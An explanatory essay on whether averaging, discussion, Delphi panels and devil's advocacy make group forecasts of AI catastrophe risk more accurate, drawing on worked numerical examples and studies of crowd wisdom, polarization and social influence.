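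The personal biases still cancel, but the average is now seven points too low. The two people can't tell which situation they are in, because they give the same answers in both.

In these examples, "optimist" means someone with a low estimate and "pessimist" means someone with a high one. The arithmetic is the same whether a personal bias comes from temperament, professional training or a favourite theory.

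### The diversity prediction theorem

The claim that an average beats its typical member follows from a short piece of algebra. Call the true value t, one person's estimate x and the average of everyone's estimates m. Each person's error splits in two:

x − t = (x − m) + (m − t)

Square both sides and average over everyone. The cross term, 2(x − m)(m − t), averages to zero, because deviations from an average always add up to zero. That leaves

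average of (x − t)² = average of (x − m)² + (m − t)²

The last term is the crowd's squared error, so

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates

The squared error of an average estimate equals the average of the individual squared errors minus the variance of the estimates. Page (2007) calls this the diversity prediction theorem in *Making the Difference*. Estimates of 1% and 9% average 5% and have a variance of 16. If the true risk is 4%, the individual squared errors are 9 and 25, which average 17, so the squared error of the average estimate is 17 − 16 = 1. If the true risk is 12%, the individual squared errors are 121 and 9, which average 65, so the squared error of the average estimate is 65 − 16 = 49.

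Page gives the example of seven experts who predicted the first dozen picks in the 2005 NFL draft. Their squared errors averaged 137.3, the variance of their predictions was 102.9, and the crowd's squared error was 34.4. The best expert's squared error was 75, so the crowd beat all seven, though Page notes that this won't always happen. Page concludes that diversity matters as much as individual ability.

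More diversity doesn't necessarily make the average more accurate, because variance and individual error can't change independently, as *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022) points out. Suppose the optimist moves from 1% to 0% and the pessimist from 9% to 10%, with the true risk still at 4%. The variance rises from 16 to 25, but the average individual squared error also rises from 17 to 26, so the crowd's squared error stays at 1. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) likewise argues that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the theorem. Low individual error guarantees low crowd error, since variance can only reduce it further, but high variance doesn't guarantee low crowd error.

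The theorem also doesn't give anyone a compelling reason to abandon their own estimate. The essay *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* objects to using it that way because it only rearranges a standard statistical formula. The theorem compares the average with a typical member of the group, so people with good evidence that they are better than typical may do best to ignore the average.

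Page's formula for the error to expect before anyone answers shows how much a larger panel can help. According to Page,

expected squared error = (average bias)² + variance / n + covariance × (n − 1) / n

Here n is the number of people, variance is the average size of one person's noise, and covariance is how much two people's noise moves together. Suppose the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.3. With a hundred people, the noise terms add up to 0.01 + 0.297, or about 0.31. Three people with unrelated noise would do almost as well, at 0.33. A panel whose members read the same essays and talk to each other may therefore reduce noise only as much as a much smaller panel whose members' noise is unrelated.

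### Bracketing

Two estimates bracket the truth when one is too high and the other too low. Larrick and Soll introduced the term in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006) and point out that when estimates bracket the truth, their average must be more accurate than the average judge under common measures of error.

The effect is easiest to see with absolute error, the distance from the truth. If the true risk is 4%, estimates of 1% and 9% are wrong by three and five points, or four on average, while their average is wrong by only one. If the true risk is 12%, they are wrong by eleven and three points, or seven on average, and their average is also wrong by seven. The same holds for larger groups. *Modelling influence and opinion evolution in online collective behaviour* (2015) explains that when everyone errs on the same side, the error of the average equals the average of the errors.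 Averaging still reduces squared error in such cases (from 65 to 49 in the second example), but only because squaring gives extra weight to large individual errors.

In three of Larrick and Soll's experiments, many participants wrongly expected averaging two people's estimates to be no more accurate than picking one of the two at random. Fewer made this mistake when the estimates fell on opposite sides of the truth more often. So some forecasters may dismiss an average of opposing views as a meaningless compromise when it would be an improvement.

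Bracketing is harder to establish for AI catastrophe than for most quantities. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so the outcome counts as 100% or 0%, and forecasts can't fall on both sides of it. They can bracket only the true risk, which nobody ever observes. Researchers can check for bracketing on questions with numerical answers, but the XPT's results are discouraging because its experts and superforecasters both guessed too low on AI test scores.

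In *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* (Fuqua School of Business), Soll says that bracketing depends on people having different perspectives, information and training. The XPT's groups differed in training, and at least one had unusual knowledge of AI, but these differences weren't enough to produce bracketing.

### The same two estimates on two scales

Suppose an optimist puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.2% and a pessimist puts it at 20%. The gap is similar to the one between the skeptic and concerned groups at the end of the 2023 study. If the true risk is 2%, the two estimates bracket it, and the plain average is

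(0.2% + 20%) / 2 = 10.1%

The average was five times the true value. The pessimist was 18 points too high and the optimist only 1.8 points too low, so the optimist's error could offset only a tenth of the pessimist's. The average was still closer to the truth than the two judges typically were, as bracketing guarantees, but the optimist alone was far more accurate.

The estimates can also be averaged on the log-odds scale, which replaces the probability p with ln(p / (1 − p)). The optimist's 0.2% becomes −6.21 and the pessimist's 20% becomes −1.39. Their average is −3.80, which converts back to 2.2%. The true risk of 2% is −3.89 on this scale, so the errors were −2.32 and +2.51. They almost cancelled because each person was wrong by a factor of about ten, in opposite directions.

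If the true risk is 30%, neither method works. The table shows the errors in percentage points.

| | Estimate | Error if true risk is 2% | Error if true risk is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.2% | −1.8 | −29.8 |
| Pessimist | 20% | +18 | −10 |
| Plain average | 10.1% | +8.1 | −19.9 |
| Log-odds average | 2.2% | +0.2 | −27.8 |

Both people, including the "pessimist", underestimated the risk, so their errors could not cancel. Changing the weights wouldn't correct the average either, because no average, on any scale, can be higher than the highest estimate in it.

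The scale affects how well errors cancel, but not whether two estimates bracket the truth. A number between 0.2% and 20% stays between them after any conversion that preserves order. The example also doesn't show that log-odds is the better scale. If the true risk were 10%, the plain average would be almost exactly right and the log-odds average would be less than a quarter of the true risk.

There is still some reason to expect errors about extinction to balance better on the log-odds scale. When forecasters multiply the probabilities of several steps, errors in the steps multiply too. Someone who puts each of five steps at four fifths of its true probability ends up about three times too low. Someone who puts each step at five quarters of its true probability ends up about three times too high. For small probabilities, those two errors almost cancel on the log-odds scale, but the plain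 average would be about 70% too high. This argument doesn't help with forecasters who start from an overall impression and never multiply anything. (The choice of scale is part of the wider problem of pooling.)

### A crowd can beat its members and still be wrong

Some research on crowds seems to support using panels of people with opposed biases. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) define a crowd as wise if a weighted or unweighted average of its members' judgments has a lower expected squared error than the judgment of a member picked at random. Some members, such as the more skilled, can be more likely to be picked than others.

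By this definition, most crowds are wise, even if their members are biased and influence one another. Davis-Stober and colleagues found that someone would have to pick a highly skilled judge almost every time to do better than the simple average. They also found that crowds are wisest when members' judgments differ systematically as much as possible, which contradicts the usual advice that judgments should be independent so that random errors cancel. This finding seems to support the case for mixed panels.

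However, this definition of wisdom measures how much more accurate the crowd is than its members, so a crowd can become wiser because its members become less accurate. The pair who said 0% and 10% were wiser than the pair who said 1% and 9%, with an improvement of 25 instead of 16, yet both averages missed the truth by one point. Davis-Stober and colleagues recognise that accuracy still depends on the direction and size of the biases. When they reanalysed sports betting data, they found that a biased crowd did better than its members but was still inaccurate.

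The same caution applies to their result that favours adding the person who differs most from a panel's existing members. Suppose two optimists both say 1% and the true risk is 4%. Adding a pessimist who says 9% raises the average to 3.7%, which cuts the error from 3 points to about 0.3. If the true risk is instead 0.5%, adding the same pessimist increases the error from 0.5 points to about 3.2.

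*Promoting Erroneous Divergent Opinions Increases the Wisdom of Crowds* (2024) comes closer to testing whether opposite biases cancel, because the researchers created the biases themselves. They gave half of a crowd a small number to consider before answering and the other half a large one, then averaged everyone's estimates. Across four experiments with 1,362 adults, this reduced the crowd's error on both estimation and forecasting tasks. So a crowd's average can be good even when its members are biased, and biasing them further in opposite directions can improve it.

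The researchers could assign people to two equal groups, and they presumably knew roughly which numbers would count as small and large. Nobody can do either for AI catastrophe. Forecasters with opposing views would disagree about whether 1% is a low anchor or a high one.

Outside the laboratory, the gains from averaging can be small. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari analysed 15,455 forecasting contests from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's long-running survey of professional economists. Each survey had an average of 35 participants. The crowd's average error was about 20%, compared with about 22% for an economist picked at random and 15% for the winner of each contest. The mean of the forecasts beat every participant in only 1.5% of contests.

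Averaging therefore removed only about a tenth of the typical error, which suggests that economists mostly erred in the same direction. (These averages depend heavily on a few contests with enormous errors. In 58% of contests, the crowd was within 5% of the right answer.)

Siqueira Neto and Fontanari give a second, less convincing reason for doubting that errors cancel. They expected lopsided sets of forecasts to have larger crowd errors, but found almost no correlation between the two (0.03). This test could easily have missed a shared bias, because forecasts can be perfectly symmetrical around the wrong number.

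### Forecasters who stay optimistic for years

Averaging the same people's answers over time would remove personal biases that come and go at random, but evidence from economics suggests that some biases last for years.

Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, studied monthly forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1991 to 2008, made by 15 to 33 forecasters at a time. Each year Patton and Timmermann ranked the forecasters from most to least optimistic about growth, divided them into thirds, and checked which third each was in the following year. If rankings didn't persist, about 33% of forecasters would stay in the same third.

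| Third for growth forecasts | Same third next year, forecasts up to 12 months ahead | Same third next year, forecasts 13 to 24 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Most optimistic | 63% | 66% |
| Middle | 43% | 52% |
| Most pessimistic | 45% | 58% |

For the longer forecasts, only 7% of the most optimistic third of forecasters had moved to the most pessimistic third a year later. Forecasters also disagreed more about the distant future. Their growth forecasts typically differed from the average by 0.42 percentage points two years ahead and by 0.07 one month ahead. Patton and Timmermann attribute the disagreement to different starting beliefs or economic models, because differences in information should matter least at long range, where current news is of little use.

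In their model, each forecast is a blend:

forecast = w × long-run belief + (1 − w) × forecast from current data

The weight w rises as the data become less useful for prediction. On this model, forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100 would consist almost entirely of the forecaster's starting belief.

This is good evidence that professionals have steady personal biases, but it isn't evidence about temperament. "Optimistic" here means higher than other forecasters in the same year, so the ranking doesn't show whether the optimists were too high or everyone else was too low. Many of the forecasters were organisations, including General Motors and the investment bank Bear Stearns, and a firm can keep the same economic model after the people who built it have left.

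Patton and Timmermann's model assumes that the forecasters' long-run beliefs balance around zero, because data on disagreement can't reveal a bias that everyone shares. The study therefore didn't test whether the biases cancelled. They say the assumption is reasonable if there are about as many optimists as pessimists. It may be a fair convenience in a model of growth forecasts, but we can't assume it for AI catastrophe when the main question is whether optimists' and pessimists' biases cancel.

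### Errors that everyone shares

Shared information is one source of shared bias. Rilling (2024) notes in *Neutral Pivoting* that shared information can bias the simple average of even a large, skilled crowd. Suppose a hundred people each give half their weight to the same published report and half to their own separate research. In the average, the report has half the weight and each person's research has 0.5%. If all these sources are equally reliable, the report should have only about 1%. Half of any error in the report carries into the average, however many people take part.

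Something like this could have happened in the XPT. One reader of the results noticed that the background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them 5%. A participant recalled that perhaps an eighth of their group had copied the structure of one published model and put in their own numbers. The effect can't have been overwhelming, since experts and superforecasters read the same material and their estimates still differed by a factor of eight.

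The form of a question can produce a much larger shared error. In a survey that accompanied the XPT, 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The organisers then showed people from the same sample ten events with known odds, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to answer again by completing the phrase "1 in X".

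| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | Percentage answer higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| AI extinction | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

At least one of the two medians for extinction from any cause must be wrong by a factor of 866 or more, the square root of 750,000. Surveying more people wouldn't help, because everyone who answers in the same format is open to the same influence. Balancing the sample between optimists and pessimists wouldn't help much either, because changing the format moved the AI answers by about 13 units on the log-odds scale, while the final medians of the skeptic and concerned groups in 2023 were only about 5 units apart.

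It isn't clear which format gave better answers. Percentages may draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99, but a list of very unlikely events may draw them towards tiny numbers. The organisers changed the format and the examples together, so the survey can't separate their effects. They also didn't test the effect on the tournament's own forecasters. Researchers could do this by randomly assigning forecasters to answer in percentages or odds.

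### What cancellation requires

Two biases can cancel only if they have opposite signs, so that the estimates fall on either side of the truth. If two groups of forecasters differ a hundredfold on the risk of AI catastrophe, the truth is more likely to lie between their estimates than if they differ twofold, because a wider range covers more possibilities. But the truth could still lie outside that range.

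The errors must also be similar in size on the scale used for averaging. An equally weighted average is closer to the truth than either estimate only if the larger error is less than three times the smaller one. For estimates of 0.2% and 20%, the plain average is closer than either if the true risk is between about 5% and 15%. The log-odds average is closer, with errors measured in log-odds, if the true risk is between about 0.7% and 7%.

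Unequal errors in opposite directions can still cancel if the larger one gets proportionally less weight. In the example with a true risk of 2%, a weighted arithmetic average would be exactly right if the pessimist had one eleventh of the weight. But calculating that weight requires knowing the true risk. In practice, weights often depend on who participates. If about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished the XPT, an average of all their individual forecasts would give superforecasters 65% of the weight, only because more experts dropped out.

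Finally, the shared error must be small, because averaging does not reduce it. Even if the personal biases of the concerned and skeptic groups of 2023 cancelled exactly, their average could still be poor if, for example, both groups had misjudged how quickly AI would advance.

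## Does discussion bring opposed groups together or drive them apart?

Unlike averaging, discussion can change the errors people already have. When like-minded people talk, they usually end up with a more extreme version of their original view. Groups with a mix of views usually don't, and in some of them the members' views move closer together. But people can come to agree more without becoming more accurate, and most of the experiments that measured accuracy used questions whose answers the researchers could look up.

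### Like-minded groups

Psychologists use the term "group polarization" for the shift in like-minded groups. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) describes it as a striking regularity. Members of such a group come to agree more with each other, so the group itself doesn't split, but they move away from people on the other side.

In *The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes* (1969), Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that discussion can make a group's shared attitudes more extreme. French secondary school students privately rated statements about President Charles de Gaulle and about Americans, discussed them in small groups until they agreed on a rating, and then gave private ratings again. They started out favourable to de Gaulle and somewhat unfavourable to Americans, and both attitudes were stronger after the discussion. The final ratings were private, so the students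 hadn't simply given way to reach agreement.

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports a 2005 experiment with 63 people from two Colorado cities, Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. They discussed same-sex civil unions, affirmative action and climate change in groups of about six, each drawn from a single city. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. The division between the cities grew, while the range of opinion within the groups shrank. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) adds that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike. These political questions had no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether anyone became more accurate.

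One explanation for group polarization is that like-minded people have a one-sided pool of arguments. Suppose three people who are worried about AI each know two arguments for danger that the other two haven't heard, and all three know the same argument against it. Three unworried people each know two separate arguments against danger, and all three know the same argument for it. Each camp's shared argument is one of the other camp's six separate arguments. Everyone starts from a 1% chance of catastrophe, doubles the odds with each argument for danger and halves them with each argument against.

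| Who talks to whom | Worried camp | Unworried camp |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2% | 0.5% |
| Each camp separately | 24% | 0.03% |
| Everyone together | 1% | 1% |

When each camp talks separately, its members hear six arguments for their own side and one against, and a fourfold gap between the camps grows to nearly 800-fold. Members respond sensibly to each argument they hear, but they forget that there are others they haven't heard. When the camps talk together, the arguments balance and the gap disappears.

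The example also suggests why real forecasters might not converge. The camps in the example converge only if each has arguments that the other hasn't heard, but the two sides in the 2023 study listed mostly the same arguments.

The other main explanation is social comparison. People compare their position with those of the people around them, and many want to hold the group's shared view at least as strongly as the average member. Someone who thinks of themselves as fairly worried about AI may find that everyone else in the group is too, and raise their risk estimate to stay "fairly worried" by the group's standards. This can happen without anyone offering an argument. In a 1986 review, the psychologist Daniel Isenberg concluded that both processes occur and that arguments usually have the larger effect.

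In *Collaborative Planning and Prediction* (2005), Roger Buehler, Deanna Messervey and Dale Griffin tested whether discussion affects optimism by asking people to predict when their group would finish a project and comparing the predictions with when the group actually finished. People were too optimistic on their own, and discussion made them more so, because they concentrated on what would help them finish and neglected what might delay them.

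This is better evidence about forecasting than the political experiments, because the projects had real finishing dates. But the bias concerned people's own work, and Buehler and colleagues didn't sort anyone by dispositional optimism. The result also doesn't show that discussion would make a group of pessimists too pessimistic.

Polarization can also distort the average of two camps' estimates, even if both camps shift by the same factor. Suppose that after each camp talks among itself, the optimists halve their estimate from 1% to 0.5% and the pessimists double theirs from 9% to 18%. The simple average rises from 5% to 9.25%, because the optimists can fall by at most one percentage point while the pessimists can rise by much more.

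Experts and superforecasters in the XPT worked in separate teams before they met, which could have caused this kind of polarization. But the teams were sorted by expertise rather than belief, and the two groups finished about as far apart as they started, so any polarization was probably small.

### Mixed groups

The best-known discussions among people with mixed views are deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. A random sample of the public reads balanced briefing materials and then discusses the issues in small groups with a moderator. Sunstein (2000) accepts that Fishkin's groups don't systematically polarize, and attributes this to the materials, which present factual claims and values on each issue.

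In one American poll, Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40% after discussions, according to Colorado Politics (2026). Many Republicans had been worried about unpaid taxes and crime, and they learned during the discussions that undocumented immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates.

That example is unusually dramatic. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues checked whether discussion generally makes attitudes more alike, more extreme, or closer to those of socially advantaged members. Across 21 deliberative polls, they found that none of these happened routinely or strongly. Attitudes within a group had a faint tendency to become more alike, and there was some movement towards the middle.

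Unlike the Colorado experiment, deliberative polls have moderators and briefing materials as well as mixed groups, so we can't credit their results to the mixing alone. The AI studies of 2022 and 2023 also had mixed discussion, and the second had moderators and reading, but the two sides hardly converged in either. One likely reason is that nobody can look up whether people will keep control of very capable AI the way they can look up whether immigrants pay taxes.

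Opposed views can also improve a group's work without bringing its members together. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), in *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, analysed millions of edits to Wikipedia and found that politically diverse teams of editors produced better articles than teams of moderates or of people on the same side. The diverse teams argued for longer and stayed closer to the substance. This may not carry over to forecasting, because editors chose what to work on, Wikipedia has detailed rules for settling disputes, and an article, unlike a forecast, can present both sides well without committing to a number.

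### Seeing other people's numbers

Forecasters often see each other's estimates without discussing them, and this alone can change their answers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich questions about geography and crime, such as the population density of Switzerland. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between attempts, some students saw their group's average answer, some saw everyone's answers, and some saw neither.

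Students who saw other answers moved towards them, but the group's average didn't become significantly more accurate. The range of answers narrowed, so the correct answer was more often near its edge or outside it. The students also became more confident, apparently because they took agreement as a sign that they were right.

Estimates can move closer together without making their average less accurate. Suppose an optimist at 1% and a pessimist at 9% see each other's estimates and move to 4% and 6%. Their average is still 5%. If the true risk is 4%, both estimates are now more accurate, and the average of their squared errors falls from 17 to 2. But if the true risk is 8%, an observer who treated the two estimates as the ends of a plausible range would have included the true risk before the exchange and missed it afterwards. That is a good reason to record people's private estimates before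 they see anyone else's.

In *Modelling influence and opinion evolution in online collective behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions on a scale from 0 to 100, saw the others' answers and tried again. The median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange, and only to 9.8 after the second.

Other experiments also found that influence improved the group's answer. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) had people estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal, and randomly assigned them to decentralized networks, centralized networks or a control group. In the decentralized networks, everyone had the same number of connections, and each person saw the average answer of a few others. In the centralized networks, one person was connected to everybody. The control group saw no other answers.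 Influence made the group's estimate more accurate in the decentralized networks but tended to make it less accurate in the centralized ones, where people moved towards the central person's estimate.

Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, tried the same approach with all-Democrat and all-Republican groups, using factual questions on which party loyalty could bias people's answers. Both parties' groups became more accurate, and their answers moved closer together. Group polarization like that seen in Colorado would have moved them further from each other and from the truth.

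The Colorado groups argued about what the government should do, while the partisan crowds exchanged numerical estimates, without arguing, on questions that had right answers. Either difference could explain the opposite results. An estimate of AI catastrophe falls between the two cases because it is a number, but people reach it largely through argument and nobody can check it.

### Who moves and who doesn't

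People respond differently to others' estimates, and this can move a group's average even if nobody learns anything new. Suppose four people put a risk at 1%, 2%, 3% and 10%. Each round, they see the group's average and move towards it. The first three close half the distance, while the person at 10% closes only a tenth.

| | Start | After one round | After two rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
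| First person | 1% | 2.5% | 3.6% | 7% |
| Second person | 2% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 7% |
| Third person | 3% | 3.5% | 4.1% | 7% |
| Fourth person | 10% | 9.4% | 8.9% | 7% |
| Average | 4% | 4.6% | 5.1% | 7% |

The group ends in complete agreement at 7%, although three of the four started at 3% or less. In this model, each person's influence on the final answer is proportional to one divided by the share of the distance they close each round. The three flexible people each have a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and the stubborn one has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. The final answer is

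(2 × 1% + 2 × 2% + 2 × 3% + 10 × 10%) / 16 = 7%

If the true risk is 3%, discussion has increased the group's error from one percentage point to four, but if it is 8%, discussion has reduced the error from four points to one. If the fourth person had been flexible and the other three stubborn, the group would have settled on 2.5%. Unless everyone is equally stubborn, discussion changes the average, and whether this helps depends on whether the stubborn people are right.

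In the experiments by Becker and colleagues, people whose first answers were more accurate tended to change them less, so they pulled the others towards the truth and improved the group's answer. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* also supports this. On questions where crowds did badly, the people who resisted influence gave much better estimates as a group than the whole crowd did. Selecting people by their stated confidence did not improve the estimates.

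Groups may still follow confident people. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) recorded how 59 people changed their answers to factual questions after seeing another person's answer and confidence. In a model based on these changes, opinions gathered around either one highly confident person or a large cluster of people with similar views.

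Stubborn people are probably no more accurate than others about AI catastrophe. Someone who knows roughly how many calories are in a meal has good reason to ignore worse guesses. A forecaster may refuse to change their estimate because they know more, but also because they have built a career on their view or, like Tetlock's hedgehogs, explain everything with one big idea. If the most stubborn forecasters of AI risk are hedgehogs, discussion would pull the group towards some of its least reliable members.

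*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) argues that even an informal conversation without a formal leader develops a structure, because some people influence others more. Communication then sometimes improves the average and sometimes harms it. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, therefore treats centralization as the key property of the network.

But centralized influence isn't always harmful. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) used a mathematical model to argue that whether influence helps depends on how accurate and varied people's opinions are at the start. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reached a similar conclusion after reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 people. Whether influence helped depended on the combination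 of network and starting estimates, rather than on either alone.

Suppose five people put a risk at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 40%, and the true figure is 1%. Their average is 8.7%, which is further from the truth than four of the five estimates. If any one of those four people dominated the discussion, the group would do better than its plain average. Estimates of AI catastrophe are often similarly lopsided, so a dominant member could improve a panel's answer, but nobody could know in advance which member that should be.

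### Does it matter whether accuracy is paid for?

Becker says in George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* that participants in the partisan experiment were motivated to be accurate, and that groups motivated to stir up controversy might behave differently. This difference in motivation could help explain why partisan crowds improved while the Colorado groups polarized, but not why Lorenz and colleagues found no improvement, since they also paid for accuracy.

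What people are paid for may also matter. In *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, people who could see others' answers moved towards the group's average when the researchers paid them for their own accuracy. This made their answers less varied and the group less accurate. When the researchers paid them for the group's accuracy instead, their answers stayed more varied and the group was more accurate. Someone who wants to be right will often copy the average, but if everyone does, the group loses the information that made the average useful.

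The XPT's organisers could pay people for persuading others and for predicting others' forecasts, but not for being right about extinction by 2100.

### Several small groups instead of one large one

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), Joaquín Navajas and colleagues asked an audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and tried to agree on an answer. The small groups kept any one person from influencing the whole crowd. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of initial answers.

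This is a surprising result, because an average of thousands of people has almost no noise left. Suppose everyone shares an error of 5 points, and each person's own error typically adds another 10 in either direction. For 5,000 people answering alone, the expected squared error of the average is

5² + 10² / 5,000 = 25.02

Suppose discussion reduces each group's own error to 6 points. If the shared error stays at 5, the average of four groups has an expected squared error of 25 + 36/4 = 34, which is worse than the large crowd's. If discussion also reduces the shared error to 2, the expected squared error is 4 + 36/4 = 13, which is much better than the crowd's. So for four groups to do reliably better than thousands of individuals, discussion must have reduced an error in the crowd's average that adding more people would not remove. One way it can do this is by eliminating absurd guesses, which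 can greatly distort a plain average.

Keeping the groups separate also limits the influence of a stubborn person with a bad estimate. That person can mislead their own group of five, but the group has only a quarter of the weight in the final average. In a single discussion among all twenty people, the same person could mislead everyone.

Researchers could estimate AI risk by putting optimists and pessimists together in several small, separate groups and averaging the groups' answers. This seems better than one large discussion, but it is much less certain that it would reduce shared errors. When a group of five estimates the height of a building, someone may remember it or work it out from the number of floors, and the others can recognise a good answer. No one in a group discussing AI catastrophe knows the answer, and if all the groups have read the same essays, their errors will be similar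 even if they never meet.

### The 2026 Delphi study

The Delphi method is designed to keep the useful parts of discussion while reducing the influence of high-status or outspoken participants. Experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers, usually more than once.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI over five years, though for most questions they rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. In later rounds they saw charts of the panel's answers, other experts' written comments, and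 summaries of those comments.

The panel's average probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5% if governments and companies took no further measures, and 12% if they took practical, cost-effective ones. These figures are far higher than the XPT's for 2030, partly because the threshold was much lower. Either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses counted as catastrophic.

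The experts largely agreed on questions such as who was most vulnerable and who was most responsible for preventing harm. They disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, which also divides optimists and pessimists. Saeri and colleagues say the Delphi method exposes such disagreements rather than resolving them. They suggest that adversarial collaboration might do better, but the 2023 study tried this with little success.

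Saeri and colleagues publish the panel's ratings but no measure of how much they changed between rounds, so their results don't show whether the feedback brought experts closer together. The data are public, so other researchers could calculate this. Comments from the experts show that some changed their minds. One raised a rating of how vulnerable schools and universities are to interacting AI systems from "minimally" to "highly" after reading others' comments. Another read the comments and still thought that organisations deploying AI were extremely vulnerable. Both experts were commenting on who might be harmed, not on the probability of catastrophe.

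The survey also made it easy for experts to keep their answers, because each new round began with their earlier ones already filled in. This saved time, but an unchanged rating could reflect either a considered decision or a wish to finish quickly.

A smaller study, *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), shows another difficulty with measuring changes in opinion. It used two rounds to find out where European experts disagreed about AI governance. Twenty-two people answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12 of the 29 participants answered both. Any change in such a panel's average could come from a change in who replied.

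### Questions with quick answers

The experiments in which influence or discussion made a group's answer more accurate mostly used factual questions, such as the number of calories in a meal or the height of a tower. The researchers already knew the answers, so they could easily measure and reward accuracy. But factual questions also gave the groups advantages that forecasters of AI catastrophe don't have. Some members knew part of the answer, and those who knew more had a good reason to stick to their estimates.

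People can also learn whom to trust if they find out who was right. *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions* (Moussaïd, Noriega Campero and Almaatouq, 2018) models groups of three whose members adjust how much they listen to each other based on past performance. The groups could develop a good pattern of influence this way, but only with repeated results to learn from. A panel on AI risk gets results on nearer-term questions, such as test scores, but none on extinction.

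Buehler and colleagues studied predictions about projects with deadlines and found that discussion made the predictions less accurate. These predictions are closer to forecasts of AI risk than calorie estimates are, because nobody knew the answer at the time. They still differ greatly from forecasts of extinction by 2100, and the people making them all wanted the same project to succeed. But the result is a reason not to assume that discussion will improve long-range forecasts just because it improves calorie estimates.

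## Do devil's advocates and red teams make group estimates more accurate?

A panel of optimists can recruit someone who is worried about AI, or it can tell one of its own members to argue as if they were worried. Either person can supply opposing arguments, but only the recruit supplies a sincere opposing estimate, because the role-player's number depends on the role.

Assigning people to argue the opposing side often helps groups make better plans and question their assumptions. There is little evidence that it makes their probability estimates more accurate, mainly because few researchers have measured those estimates.

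### How the procedures work

A panel that estimates a 1% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 could test that estimate through devil's advocacy. The panel first writes down its estimate and reasons. One member, or a small group called a red team, is then assigned to look for weak points in the reasoning, without having to defend an alternative. The panel answers the criticisms and revises its case.

Dialectical inquiry takes more work. Half the panel presents its case and lists its assumptions, such as "companies will notice dangerous behaviour in time". The other half builds a complete rival case on the opposite assumptions. The two halves then debate which assumptions hold up, and the whole panel bases a new estimate on those. Richard Cosier, a management researcher, considers the rival case the fundamental difference from devil's advocacy, and suggests that groups might get the same benefits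 from criticism alone.

In a premortem, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein, the panel assumes that it has already failed. Members imagine that it is 2100 and AI has killed a tenth of humanity. Each person privately writes down how this happened, and the panel then discusses the explanations. A worried panel could do the reverse and explain why the century passed safely. Because every member criticizes the panel's view, nobody has to dissent alone.

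Someone working alone can consider the opposite by asking why their judgment might be wrong, or how they would have treated the same evidence if it had pointed the other way.

Studies of premortems have mostly measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan for a flu epidemic more than other ways of criticising the plan did. That is useful if people are overconfident. But the intelligence analysts Mandel and Barnes studied were already too cautious, so lowering their confidence would have made their calibration worse.

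### Better plans, but few probabilities

The best-known comparison of these procedures is a laboratory study by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986). Groups made a strategic business decision using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or ordinary consensus. The first two methods both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. However, the consensus groups were happier, accepted their decisions more readily and were keener to work together again.

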